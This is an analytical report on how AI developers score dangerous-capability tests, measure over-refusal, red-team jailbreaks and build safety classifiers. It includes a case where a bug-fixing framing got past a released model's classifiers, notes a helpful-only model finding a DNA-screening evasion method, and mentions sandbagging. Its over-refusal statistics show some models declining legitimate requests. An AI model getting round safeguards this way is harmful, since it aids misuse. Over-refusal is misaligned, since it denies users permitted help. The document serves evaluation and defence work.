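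A developer who wants to show that a model is below a danger threshold should therefore use the upper bound. If the upper bound is below the threshold, the model would have stayed below it even if it had answered every refused question correctly. A high upper bound is weak evidence that a model is above the threshold, because refusals may have raised the score. The raw score is better evidence for that claim.

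### When the answered-only score misleads

The answered-only score assumes that the model would do as well on the questions it refused as on those it answered. For the first model above, that means getting 40 of the 50 refused questions right. If those questions were harder and it would have got only 20 right, its true score would be 70%, not the answered-only score of 80%. If they were easier and it would have got 48 right, its true score would be 84%.

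Safety training teaches models to refuse the most dangerous questions, which may well be more specialised than the rest, so refusals aren't random. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, encountered this when it tested an early version of GPT-5.5 in April 2026. On a test about dangerous human pathogens, the model refused 0.1% of the questions and scored 64.7%. Only two models scored higher on the questions they answered: GPT-5.4, which refused 35% of the test, and Claude Opus 4, which refused over 90%.

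Opus 4's score therefore comes from less than a tenth of the test and is poor evidence that Opus 4 knew more than GPT-5.5. A fairer comparison would score both models only on the questions that both answered.

All three rules also assume that a reply is either an answer or a refusal. In SecureBio's protein-design tasks, GPT-5.5 often said it couldn't help, suggested a safer alternative, and then gave information that solved part of the original task. On one planning task, it made a refusal statement in every run and still earned points. If those runs counted as refusals, the upper bound for that task would be 100%, and there would be no answered-only score. The most informative score comes from ignoring the refusal statements and grading the rest of what the model wrote.

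SecureBio saw the same thing in a test where the model designs DNA fragments to get past order screening. GPT-5.5 fully or partly refused 23% of the time, but usually still submitted a partially correct answer. Safe completion probably makes such replies more common.

### OpenAI's adjustment for Astra

OpenAI uses four biology tests to help decide whether a model reaches its "High" threshold, meaning the model could meaningfully help a novice create a known severe threat. All four tests cover laboratory work, mostly troubleshooting failed experiments. OpenAI detects refusals with probes, which are usually simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. It counts each refusal as a success, which it says gives a "conservative upper bound".

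OpenAI publishes both the raw and adjusted scores, so readers can calculate the answered-only score. The answered-only scores in the table are based on the assumption that refused questions received zero in the raw score.

| Test | Raw | Answered-only (calculated) | Upper bound | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.8% | 60.2% | 63.1% | 31% |
| ProtocolQA (errors in published protocols) | 41.4% | 43.1% | 45.4% | 54% |
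| Tacit knowledge | 63.3% | 86.4% | 90.0% | 80% |
| TroubleshootingBench (unpublished protocols) | 48.4% | 57.0% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

The adjustment adds 4 to 27 points but changes the pass-or-fail result on only one test. Astra passes the virology and TroubleshootingBench thresholds on its raw scores. It fails ProtocolQA even on its upper bound. The upper bound is useful here because it shows that refusals don't account for the failure.

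The exception is the tacit-knowledge test, a set of 60 multiple-choice questions whose answers are obscure to people without hands-on experience or contacts in the field. Going by the percentages, Astra got 38 right and 6 wrong, and refused 16. To reach the 80% threshold, it would need 10 of those 16, and random guessing among the four options would get it about 4. The 90% figure alone doesn't show that Astra would have passed, but it probably would have, unless the refused questions were much harder than the ones it answered.

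OpenAI concluded that Astra was above the threshold on three of the four tests, compared with two on raw scores, and treated it as High as a precaution. OpenAI is also considering dropping the tacit-knowledge test and TroubleshootingBench, because models may now score too close to the maximum to be distinguished.

The upper bound accounts only for refusals, so the model's true capability may be higher. OpenAI warns that all its tests may underestimate what a model can do, since better prompting, more training or longer runs might bring out more. If a probe misses a refusal, the question still counts as wrong. The adjustment also can't correct for sandbagging.

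### Do more refusals look like more skill?

With this adjustment, a model can raise its score by refusing more, so an apparent gain over an older model may come from the scoring. OpenAI says that Astra refused notably more often than earlier models on some of the High tests, and it attributes the very large jumps in score mostly to safety training.

Comparing Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, gives some idea of how much of the gain is real. In its system card for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI reports 55.5% on virology, 43.5% on ProtocolQA and 48.0% on TroubleshootingBench. Astra's upper bounds are about 8, 2 and 15 points higher, respectively, but its raw scores are less than half a point higher on virology and TroubleshootingBench, and 2 points lower on ProtocolQA.

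It isn't clear which comparison is right. The Sol card describes the adjustment only for the tacit-knowledge test, which suggests the other three scores are raw. The Astra card says OpenAI counted refusals as successes in previous cards too, but doesn't specify which tests. The virology sets also differ slightly, with 350 questions for Sol and 322 for Astra.

If Sol's scores are raw, nearly all of Astra's apparent gain on these three tests comes from the adjustment. Astra could still be better, because it matched Sol's raw score on TroubleshootingBench despite refusing about 15% of the questions. If Sol refused very little, Astra must either have done better on the questions it answered or have refused mostly questions it would have got wrong.

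SecureBio's tests of Astra, which OpenAI summarises in the card, are somewhat useful here because they exclude refusals for both models. Astra scored 57.8% on the virology test, against about 54% for Sol. It scored lower than Sol on the pathogen test (65.9% against 66.5%) and on a test of rare expert knowledge (61.6% against 67.6%). These results suggest at most a small improvement in virology and no general improvement in biological knowledge, although scores based only on answered questions have their own problems.

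The tacit-knowledge test shows the pattern from the invented example in real models. GPT-5.4 had a raw score of 65% and an adjusted score, the upper bound, of 83.8%. Astra's raw score was about 2 points lower, and its upper bound was 6 points higher. The answered-only score rose from 80% for GPT-5.4 to 86% for Astra. Each model answered fewer than 50 questions, so that rise could easily be chance.

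### Testing a helpful-only model instead

A developer can avoid most of this by testing a helpful-only model. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the version of Sol that OpenAI planned to release refused the DNA-screening task outright, so its raw score would be zero and its upper bound 100%. A helpful-only version, which SecureBio calls "railfree", got the highest score SecureBio had seen. It reliably found a known method of evading one commercial screening algorithm, though the method would be inconvenient in practice.

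Helpful-only scores also make models easier to compare, because evaluators don't have to ask whether refusals lowered one model's score. On the same task, helpful-only Astra scored 0.728 and helpful-only Sol scored 0.726. Astra did produce the first response to get full credit on both grading criteria, but SecureBio's experts had doubts about how efficient and reliable the method would be. There is little sign that Astra is much more capable than Sol on this task.

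OpenAI reports helpful-only results in its tests for the higher "Critical" threshold, because it has trained its models to refuse many requests in those areas. On three new tests it gives scores for both versions of Astra:

| Test | Ordinary Astra | Helpful-only Astra | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effects of mutations on a human protein | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Coronavirus entry into cells | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
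| Evolution of viruses that infect bacteria (lower is better) | 13.13 | 12.58 | 9.40 |

The helpful-only version did slightly better on two tests and slightly worse on the protein test, and neither version came close to a threshold. If refusals had been lowering the ordinary model's scores, the helpful-only version should have done much better. Its lower score on the protein test could be noise or a small loss of skill.

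A helpful-only model can still refuse occasionally, and its training may have changed it in other ways, but these seem like smaller problems than a 27-point range between 63% and 90%. OpenAI could also have given helpful-only Astra the 60 tacit-knowledge questions, and the result would probably have been more useful than either figure.

### Questions mild enough to answer

Outside researchers usually can't get a helpful-only version of a commercial model. Bowen and colleagues instead gave o1, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro about 400 chemistry questions from WMDP, the multiple-choice benchmark that the Safety Gap study also used. The models refused almost none of the questions, so the three scoring rules give nearly the same result.

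GPT-4o matched o1's 70–75% on these questions. But when the researchers rewrote some of them as openly dangerous requests, GPT-4o complied with about half, far more often than o1. If they had used the dangerous requests to measure capability and marked refusals as wrong, GPT-4o would probably have looked several times as capable as o1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro refused about as often as o1 but scored lower on the original questions, at about 55% and 45%.

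Bowen and colleagues treat the multiple-choice score as a lower bound on what the model could do without safeguards. That is reasonable as far as refusals are concerned, but a multiple-choice score can also overstate how useful a model is to an attacker.

A multiple-choice format doesn't prevent refusals by itself. Astra refused a larger share of OpenAI's tacit-knowledge test, which is multiple-choice, than of the other three High tests. Harmless content prevents refusals, but the more harmless the questions are, the less directly they measure the ability that worries people.

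A new model can also refuse questions that were mild enough for an earlier model to answer. SecureBio left overtly hazardous material out of its virology test, and the early GPT-5.5 refused none of the 322 questions. Five months later, Astra apparently refused about 7% of OpenAI's 322-question version. Anyone who uses such a test as a proxy has to check the refusal rate again for each new model.

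### Scores before and after mitigation

OpenAI used to report results from both kinds of model side by side. Bowen and colleagues praise its 2024 o1 system card for giving detailed results before and after mitigation on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tasks. This format makes refusals much easier to interpret, because the difference between the scores shows how much of the model's capability the safeguards block.

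The two scores also had different uses. OpenAI's *o3-mini system card* reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group recommended rating the pre-mitigation model as Medium risk overall. But release depended on the post-mitigation score, which had to be Medium or lower. If that score was High, OpenAI could still continue developing the model. Refusals were a good result for the release decision, but an error to remove when estimating capability.

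OpenAI's *deep research system card* used the same two columns for prompt injection, where someone hides malicious instructions in material the model reads. The columns show how often attacks succeeded before and after OpenAI added safety training and limits on what the system could do.

For Astra, OpenAI gives helpful-only results on most of the Critical biology tests, but on the High tests it estimates capability from the safety-trained model by adjusting for refusals. This adjustment works well enough for ProtocolQA, where the raw score and the upper bound are only 4 points apart and both are below the threshold, but it works badly for tacit knowledge, where the raw score is below the threshold and the upper bound is above it.

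## How do developers test what the deployed system will still give away?

Developers test the released version to measure how much harmful help it still gives, both to someone who simply asks and to someone who works hard to get around the safeguards. Refusals distort a capability score, but in these tests they are the result developers hope for.

### What each published figure includes

Developers often test only some of a deployed system's layers. The system cards for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra contain results for several combinations of trained model, system prompt and classifiers.

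| Published result | What the test included |
|---|---|
| Opus 5, harmless-response rate through the programming interface (API) | The trained model alone |
| Opus 5, harmless-response rate on claude.ai | The model and a near-final system prompt |
| Opus 5, attempts to get help with cyberattacks | The model with its classifiers |
| Astra, safe-completion rate and scores against known jailbreaks | The trained model alone |
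| Astra, SecureBio's biology requests | The model with safeguards |
| Astra, searches for new jailbreaks | The model with safeguards |

Most of the precise percentages in both cards come from testing a model without its classifiers. OpenAI tests Astra this way to check that the model's own behaviour is good enough. This is sensible, because a developer that tested only the whole system might not notice the model getting worse if a strong filter blocked its harmful output. But these percentages don't show how often a harmful request gets through the whole system.

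Multiplying the failure rates of the layers gives the failure rate of the complete system only if the layers fail independently. Suppose a model helps with 4% of harmful requests and a classifier misses 10%. If the failures are independent, 0.4% of harmful requests get through. If the classifier misses every request the model helps with, 4% get through and the classifier has added nothing. OpenAI trains Astra's biology refusals separately from its classifiers to make shared failures less likely, but only a test of the complete system can show whether this worked.

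### Harmless answers and needless refusals

Anthropic's harmless-response rate is the share of harmful requests for which the model's response does not help with the harm. OpenAI's safe-completion rate is the share of responses and actions that its safety policies allow. Under both measures, a model can succeed by refusing or by giving a safe answer.

A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on a test that used only harmful requests. To catch this, developers also measure over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that the model declines. Anthropic uses harmless requests on sensitive subjects, because hardly any model refuses requests on ordinary ones. Its harmful and harmless requests cover the same 16 policy areas in seven languages.

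| Model | Harmless answers, API | Harmless answers, claude.ai | Over-refusal, API | Over-refusal, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Opus 4.8 | 97.46% | 98.79% | 0.35% | 0.55% |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.65% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Fable 5 | 96.94% | 98.51% | 0.01% | 0.49% |

All four models gave fewer harmful answers on claude.ai, where they had a system prompt, than through the API, but they also refused more harmless requests. For Opus 5, harmful answers fell from 3.66% to 1.46%, while refusals of harmless requests rose about fivefold from a very low level. The system prompt may not account for all of the difference, because the claude.ai results for Opus 5 come only from tests where the model reasoned before answering, while the API results mix tests with and without reasoning.

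These results are for single requests, and longer conversations can be much harder to handle safely. To test them, Anthropic has another Claude model play a user who follows an expert-written script and gradually steers the conversation towards harm. The tested model passes only if it behaves appropriately throughout. On suicide and self-harm, Opus 5 gave harmless answers to 99.28% of risky single requests through the API, but passed only 69% of the conversations. With the claude.ai system prompt, it passed 90% of the conversations. Both conversation figures have a margin of error of 9 points.

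Astra's results also show that a model can become safer while refusing more harmless requests. In OpenAI's biology tests of the model alone, unsafe answers to the most severe requests fell from 5.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.2% for Astra, and unsafe answers to dual-use requests fell from 8.9% to 3.0%. But over-refusal doubled, from 1.1% to 2.2%. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better than Sol both at handling unsafe requests and at avoiding unnecessary refusals. The claim about unnecessary refusals may be true overall, but it isn't true of biology.

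SecureBio found the same pattern when it tested Astra with safeguards. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought a model should refuse, compared with 66.2% for Sol. It also refused 4.7% of the harmless requests, compared with 1% for Sol.

Astra scored lower with its safeguards on in SecureBio's test than without them in OpenAI's, but the two tests use different requests and score replies differently. SecureBio decides for itself which requests a model should refuse, and it counts refusals rather than safe answers. A reply counts as a refusal if a filter blocks it or a panel of models judges that it doesn't give a substantive answer. A safe completion that answers the permitted part of a question may therefore count against Astra in SecureBio's test but in its favour in OpenAI's. The 17% of replies that didn't count as refusals are not all dangerous failures, and SecureBio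 noted in its earlier assessment of Sol that the risk in such answers varies a lot.

### Grading how harmful an answer is

A pass-or-fail score rates a vague hint and a complete set of instructions as equally bad. Graded scores are meant to distinguish them. The MATS and Anthropic Fellows researchers used StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests with a grader that scores refusals as zero and gives other answers more points the more specific and convincing they are.

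*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter test of Anthropic's safeguards. A language model writes a list of criteria for each dangerous question, and a model is then called several more times to check how many of them an answer meets. The answer counts as harmful if it meets at least half as many criteria as an answer from a model without safeguards. This comparison shows how much of the unprotected model's help the attacker still got.

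Getting around safeguards often makes a model less useful. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on science questions from GPQA. Its accuracy was normally 74.2%, but it fell to 32.3% under one jailbreak and 49% under another. A test that only recorded whether the model complied would count both jailbreaks as complete successes. The gap between the two results suggests that someone could find a jailbreak that reduces accuracy less.

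The halfway mark is somewhat arbitrary. An answer that meets 40% of the criteria counts as harmless, even if it contains the one fact the attacker was missing.

Developers measure a classifier's coverage, the share of harmful examples that it flags. Anthropic reports that the cyber classifiers on Opus 5 have nearly the same coverage as those on Fable 5 but block much less defensive coding. Coverage depends on where the examples come from. For one comparison of how often its models block searches for software flaws, Anthropic sampled traffic from its own monitoring probes. Requests that the probes missed presumably could not enter the sample, so the comparison wouldn't show whether the classifiers missed them too.

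### Why hard test sets don't give everyday failure rates

OpenAI builds its main safety tests around real conversations that its existing models handled badly, because its older tests had become too easy to show differences between new models. Error rates on these tests are much higher than in ordinary use, as OpenAI warns, because the tests leave out nearly all the easy conversations.

The effect is even stronger when the prompts come from an attacker. OpenAI used other models to write prompts that would jailbreak earlier GPT models, then kept them as a fixed test. The table shows how often Sol and Astra withheld unsafe help when tested without production safeguards.

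| Prompts | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 98.3% |
| Cyber | 59.0% | 91.5% |

Sol answered 10.3% of severe biology prompts safely in a test built only from jailbreaks. In the biology tests described earlier, which aren't built only from jailbreaks, it answered 94.3% of severe requests safely. The rate in everyday use would depend on how many people ask for harmful things and how many of them use a good jailbreak, and neither test measures either number.

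The comparison between the models is also somewhat unfair to the earlier ones, because the attackers designed these prompts to beat them. Those models were bound to do badly, and Astra might do well partly because nobody had tailored the prompts to its weaknesses. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data, so Astra's results on them are good evidence that it has learned more than a list of known tricks. They don't show how it would do against prompts written specifically for it.

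A model can also score high by refusing too often. GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model in the same family, scored higher than Sol in every row of that table. OpenAI notes that some of Luna's higher scores may reflect a general tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones.

### Trying to break the safeguards

Running a fixed set of known jailbreaks takes few resources and shows whether an old weakness has come back. To find new weaknesses, developers need attackers that adapt to the model.

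Such an attacker can be another model. Anthropic uses a helpful-only model to imitate a human red-teamer, presumably because an ordinary model might refuse. The attacker can call the protected Opus 5 up to 400 times on each task. It receives a notice when a safeguard blocks a request, and can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. The tasks include building ransomware and stealing data inside an isolated environment, and a program checks whether the attack worked. Anthropic reports a very low success rate, similar to that for Fable 5.

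OpenAI also lets many of its automated attackers read Astra's private reasoning and the internal rules that the safeguards enforce, which outsiders can't see. One part of this testing used the equivalent of about 200,000 hours on an A100, a type of AI processor, counting only the computation by the model under attack. Old jailbreaks failed to produce a working exploit on ExploitBench, but the testing found new jailbreaks that got help with developing exploits. OpenAI then added protections against them.

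People can come up with ideas that automated attackers miss. Anthropic hired outside companies to test Opus 5's cyber safeguards. Trajectory Labs spent about 100 hours and completed one of the tasks, using prompts that it didn't expect to work on other tasks. 10a Labs spent about 16 hours and completed none. Gray Swan, a company that builds automated red-teaming tools, made 150 automated attempts at each task and also completed none.

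Developers also run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for the weaknesses they report. Bounties bring in more people and give them a reason to disclose a jailbreak instead of using or selling it. However, people may stop looking if the reward is too small for the work.

Testers are particularly interested in universal jailbreaks, which work on many forbidden requests with little change. Someone planning a serious attack usually needs help with a series of problems, and without a universal jailbreak would have to find a new way around the safeguards for each one. Breadth is therefore one of the four things Anthropic considers when it rates a jailbreak. The others are how much the jailbreak adds to what the attacker could already do, how much work it takes to turn it into a real attack, and how easily people can find it.

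OpenAI rates a jailbreak by how much forbidden help it unlocks and how much it damages the model's abilities. Four private organisations found no jailbreak in Astra that met OpenAI's criteria, even though they had more information than ordinary users, including which safeguard had blocked a request. This is encouraging, but it doesn't mean Astra has no jailbreaks, because OpenAI's own searches had found ones that gave some forbidden help.

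### Counting attempts

An attacker can usually try again, so a low failure rate on a single attempt may be misleading. OpenAI accounts for this in its tests with adaptive attackers. Each attacker gets *n* attempts, and Astra passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them.

Suppose each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success. The chance that one attempt fails is 0.995. If the attempts are independent, the chance that 200 of them all fail is 0.995 multiplied by itself 200 times, or about 0.37. The attacker therefore has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once:

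1 − (1 − 0.005)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% |
| 15 | 7% |
| 200 | 63% |
| 400 | 87% |

The same arithmetic limits what testers can conclude when every attempt fails. If each of Gray Swan's 150 attempts on a task had a 2% chance of success, all of them would still fail about 5% of the time. The 150 failures are therefore hard to reconcile with a success rate much above 2%, but they don't rule out 1%, which would be enough for an attacker who keeps trying.

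All of this assumes that attempts are independent, but real attempts aren't. An attacker may learn from each refusal and become more likely to succeed, or may repeat the same idea and get the same refusal every time. The failure rate may also differ greatly between tasks. If the safeguards always fail on one task in 200 and never fail on the others, the average failure rate is 0.5%, but 200 attempts at one of the other tasks would all be unsuccessful.

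In a published test, Gray Swan measured whether prompt injections could make Astra take harmful actions. The estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts, averaged over the scenarios, was 8.5%, compared with 27% for Sol. This result doesn't show how likely a longer attack is to succeed. If every attempt were independent and equally likely to work, Astra's rate would be about 0.6% per attempt and would reach 69% after 200 attempts. If 8.5% of the scenarios were breakable and the rest were completely safe, the rate would stay at 8.5% regardless of the number of attempts. The actual rate after 200 attempts is probably between these two figures, and testers can only find out by making more attempts.

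### What classifiers add

The best public evidence on classifiers comes from Anthropic's work to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a design in which one classifier checks the user's request and another checks the model's answer as the model writes it. Anthropic trained both on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a written description of harmful and permissible content. When the threat changes, the developer can rewrite the description and generate new training data.

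According to Cunningham and colleagues, this system refused 0.38% of production traffic and added 23% to computing costs. Its second classifier also checked the answer without seeing the question, so it could miss answers that look harmless on their own but are harmful in response to the question.

The newer design therefore uses an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer in the context of the conversation. Cunningham and colleagues compared it with their own version of the older system by asking red-teamers to find universal jailbreaks for eight dangerous questions. They counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it got harmful answers to more than five of the questions.

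They then tried to reduce the computation the exchange classifier needs. In the two-stage version, a small classifier checks all traffic and passes about 10% of it to a larger one. The small classifier can be overcautious because a false alarm triggers a second check instead of blocking the user. The figures in the last column are calculated from the published ratios.

| System | Red-team queries | High-risk jailbreaks | Jailbreaks per 100,000 queries | Computing cost (older design = 1) |
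|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 1 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Two-stage exchange classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | about 0.3 |

The exchange classifier's rate was half that of the older design, but it is based on only two jailbreaks. If the two systems were equally strong, a difference at least this favourable to the exchange classifier would occur by chance about one time in four. The two-stage system had the same low rate over many more queries, which makes the improvement more believable, although the questions and payments had changed by then.

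The final version replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, which reuses activations the model has already computed, so the first check needs almost no extra compute. The second stage combines a probe with a separate classifier because the two detect somewhat different things. The whole system uses less than a fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier. If the older design in the comparison used as much compute as the original, which added 23%, the new one would add a little under 1%.

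Red-teamers spent more than 1,700 hours on this final system, and none found a jailbreak that got it to answer all eight questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. Cunningham and colleagues report that this system was the most robust of those they tested.

OpenAI uses a similar arrangement for Astra. Fast classifiers, including some that read the model's activations, pick out conversations about biology or cybersecurity. A reasoning model then decides whether to block the answer. In higher-risk uses, the system can pause an answer partway through while it checks for harmful content.

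#### How many harmless requests do they block?

Cunningham and colleagues ran the final system in the background on production traffic, where it flagged 0.05% of requests, or one in 2,000. The 2025 system refused about one in 260. Some of the flagged requests were presumably harmful, so the new system would probably block less than 0.05% of all requests by mistake.

But these mistakes affect some users more than others. Most people never ask about anything close to weapons, while a virologist may do so all day. Suppose one request in 500 comes from legitimate research near the boundary. If all the flagged requests came from this group, the system would block a quarter of the group's requests, and the overall rate would still be 0.05%. This is an extreme case, but it shows why a developer should also measure false blocks among the researchers most likely to experience them. SecureBio's figure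 of 4.7% for Astra is closer to this, since it comes from a test designed around biology.

### Why the results are a lower bound

Bowen and colleagues pointed out that tests with safeguards in place give only a lower bound on the harm, because testers can miss a jailbreak. For example, in the main red-teaming programme for Anthropic's two-stage classifiers, nobody found a jailbreak that got the system to answer all eight questions in about as much detail as an unprotected model would. But in a footnote, Cunningham and colleagues add that experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the same system, with substantial effort and automated tools.

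The amount of effort also matters when comparing tests. Red-teamers needed an average of 27 hours to find each of the four jailbreaks that worked on all eight questions in the older system, and 100 hours to find the only such jailbreak for the exchange classifier. These figures are the red-teamers' own estimates and concern weapons questions, so they don't transfer exactly to Opus 5's cyber safeguards. Still, 16 hours without a success is weak evidence of robustness, and even 100 hours is not a lot.

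Developers can reasonably reply that a safeguard doesn't have to stop every attempt if they notice the attack and fix the weakness before the attacker can do much with it. OpenAI argues that someone trying to make a biological weapon would probably need repeated help with different problems, so a single harmful answer is less worrying than continued access. It can restrict or ban the accounts of users who keep asking for dangerous help, and it has a team that responds to new jailbreaks.

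Bans can greatly reduce an attacker's chance of succeeding through repeated attempts. Suppose again that each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, but also a 2% chance of getting the attacker banned. Without bans, the attacker would be nearly certain to succeed after enough attempts. With them, the chance of succeeding before losing the account is only 20%. But someone who can open five accounts has a 67% chance, so bans are much more useful when new accounts are hard to get.

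Fast repair also works better against projects that need months of advice, because it can interrupt them, than against threats that need only one answer, which someone may already have saved. In cybersecurity, one working exploit may be enough to cause serious damage. A successful jailbreak may also go unnoticed, since it has got past at least some of the safeguards that might have detected it. Earlier failed attempts may be easier to spot.

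Rapid detection should therefore count as protection, but developers need to test it as they test refusals. They could have red-teamers use a new jailbreak on the live system without warning the response team. They would then measure how long the team takes to notice and fix the problem, and how much harmful help the red-teamers get in the meantime.

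## Who can use a model without its full safeguards?

The safeguards on a deployed system vary by user. Developers now release one model at several levels of protection, so a company that defends critical software may get help from it that the public can't. Some people bypass these levels entirely because they work for the developer, have stolen a model's weights, or have downloaded public weights.

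### One model, several levels of protection

In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same weights. It offered Fable 5 to everyone, with extra classifiers as safeguards. It lifted some of those safeguards for Mythos 5, which it offered only to a small number of vetted partners.

The extra classifiers on Fable 5 flag requests that involve cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, building frontier AI models, or "distillation", which means training another model on Fable's answers. When a classifier flags a request in Anthropic's apps, the request goes to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user gets a notice. Fable 5 therefore performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks, and about as well as Mythos 5 on tasks the classifiers don't flag.

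Organisations get Mythos 5 through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defenders of critical software. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reports that the programme had just grown from about 50 organisations to roughly 200 in more than 15 countries. Mythos 5 has the same weights as Fable 5, so it keeps any refusals that Anthropic trained into them. It isn't a helpful-only model, and Anthropic needed a separate helpful-only version for some of its biology tests.

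Access can also differ by subject. VKTR reports that Anthropic planned to give some biomedical researchers a version without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cyber safeguards. A vaccine researcher has little use for software exploits, so the cyber safeguards hardly hinder their work, and they limit the damage if someone else gets into the account.

OpenAI varies the safeguards on GPT-6 Astra by account. In its announcement of 1 September, OpenAI said a small group of testers would be the first to use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work, but didn't say how it chose them. Other defenders would follow through Daybreak Blue, the access level used for Astra's published test results. Astra refuses a broader range of cyber requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher-risk than it does from ordinary accounts.

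| Version | Who can use it | What it will do | What stays blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 (June) | The public | General work | Many requests on cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, distillation and frontier AI development |
| Mythos 5 | Vetted Glasswing partners | Advanced cybersecurity | Subjects where Anthropic kept its safeguards |
| Planned biology access | Some biomedical researchers | Advanced biology and chemistry | Advanced cybersecurity |
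| Opus 5 (July) | The public | Search source code for flaws | Searching compiled programs for flaws |
| Fable 5.1 (September) | The public | Find software flaws | Developing exploits for them |
| Astra, ordinary account | The public | General work | Advanced cybersecurity |
| Astra, higher-risk account | Users OpenAI has flagged | General work | A wider range of cyber requests |
| Astra, Daybreak Blue | Selected cyber defenders | Advanced defensive work | Not specified in OpenAI's announcement |

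Safeguards can change within months. At launch, Fable 5 blocked most searches for software flaws. Three months later, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced that the new version could search for them, and that its cyber safeguards blocked 60% fewer harmless requests by mistake. Anthropic attributes part of this improvement to allowing these searches. A developer can reduce false alarms by making its classifiers more accurate or by allowing more requests, but allowing more also gives the public more access to risky help.

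Anthropic also updated the biology safeguards in August. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the update reduced the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests. Most of the reduction should be in everyday questions about symptoms and lab results. This is a large change for doctors and students, and it suggests that the original safeguards caught many harmless questions.

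Users don't always know which level of safeguards applies to them. Willison (2026) quoted the first version of Fable 5's system card, in which Anthropic said it would make the model less effective at frontier AI development without telling users, for example by changing the prompt or steering the model's activations. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Two days after the launch, it replaced these hidden safeguards with a visible switch to an Opus model.

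The hidden version would have been a problem for outside evaluators as well as customers, because an answer the developer has secretly weakened looks like the model's best effort. Testers can at least count refusals and correct for them, as OpenAI did with Astra's biology scores.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5

On 12 June, when Fable 5 had been available for three days, Anthropic received a US export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the directive gave no details of the security concern.

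The fullest account of what happened is Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), though Anthropic is an interested party. Researchers at Amazon got past Fable 5's classifiers with what amounted to a request for ordinary bug-fixing. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

When Anthropic tested other models, several less capable ones, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could reproduce the exploit code, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed nothing unique to Mythos 5.

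It also explained why the classifiers had blocked this kind of request. Anthropic sets them to react to many requests that are probably harmless, as a "safety margin" around the dangerous ones, and made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Someone who finds a minor jailbreak may get through the margin without getting close to anything dangerous.

This is good evidence against the claim that Amazon's researchers had obtained dangerous help, but weaker evidence about what else someone could have obtained with the technique. Anthropic described the vulnerabilities as relatively simple and already known, so it isn't surprising that weaker models could find them. A better test would have used the same technique on problems that only Mythos 5 can solve.

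Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. On 26 June, the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the export controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* attributes the end of the 18-day standoff to this one classifier.

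The filter changed less than the 99% figure suggests. When it blocks a request, Fable 5 passes the request to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had just shown could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same exploit code. Someone who uses the Amazon technique on those vulnerabilities can presumably still get the answer, unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards block the request. The filter does protect against misuse on harder tasks, where the difference between the two models matters, but it also makes Fable 5 flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

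It is hard to tell from the outcome what the government would have accepted as safe enough. Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model. Anthropic reports that CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, examined the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the government's testers had no major objection to the old safeguards, which were in place when the government ordered the withdrawal.

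Anthropic argued that a general rule of withdrawing models over one narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases. That is probably true, since no developer claims to have a model that nobody can jailbreak. But the government's alarm is also understandable. Fable 5 had the same weights as a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous for the public, and differed only in its safeguards. In June there was no agreed way to determine how much more of the model's capabilities someone could reach after any given bypass.

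Anthropic has since started work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common jailbreak severity scale that uses the four criteria described earlier. Fortune (2026) reports that the plan includes a shared playbook for responding to jailbreaks. Anthropic also promised to let the government test its safeguards, as well as its models, before major releases.

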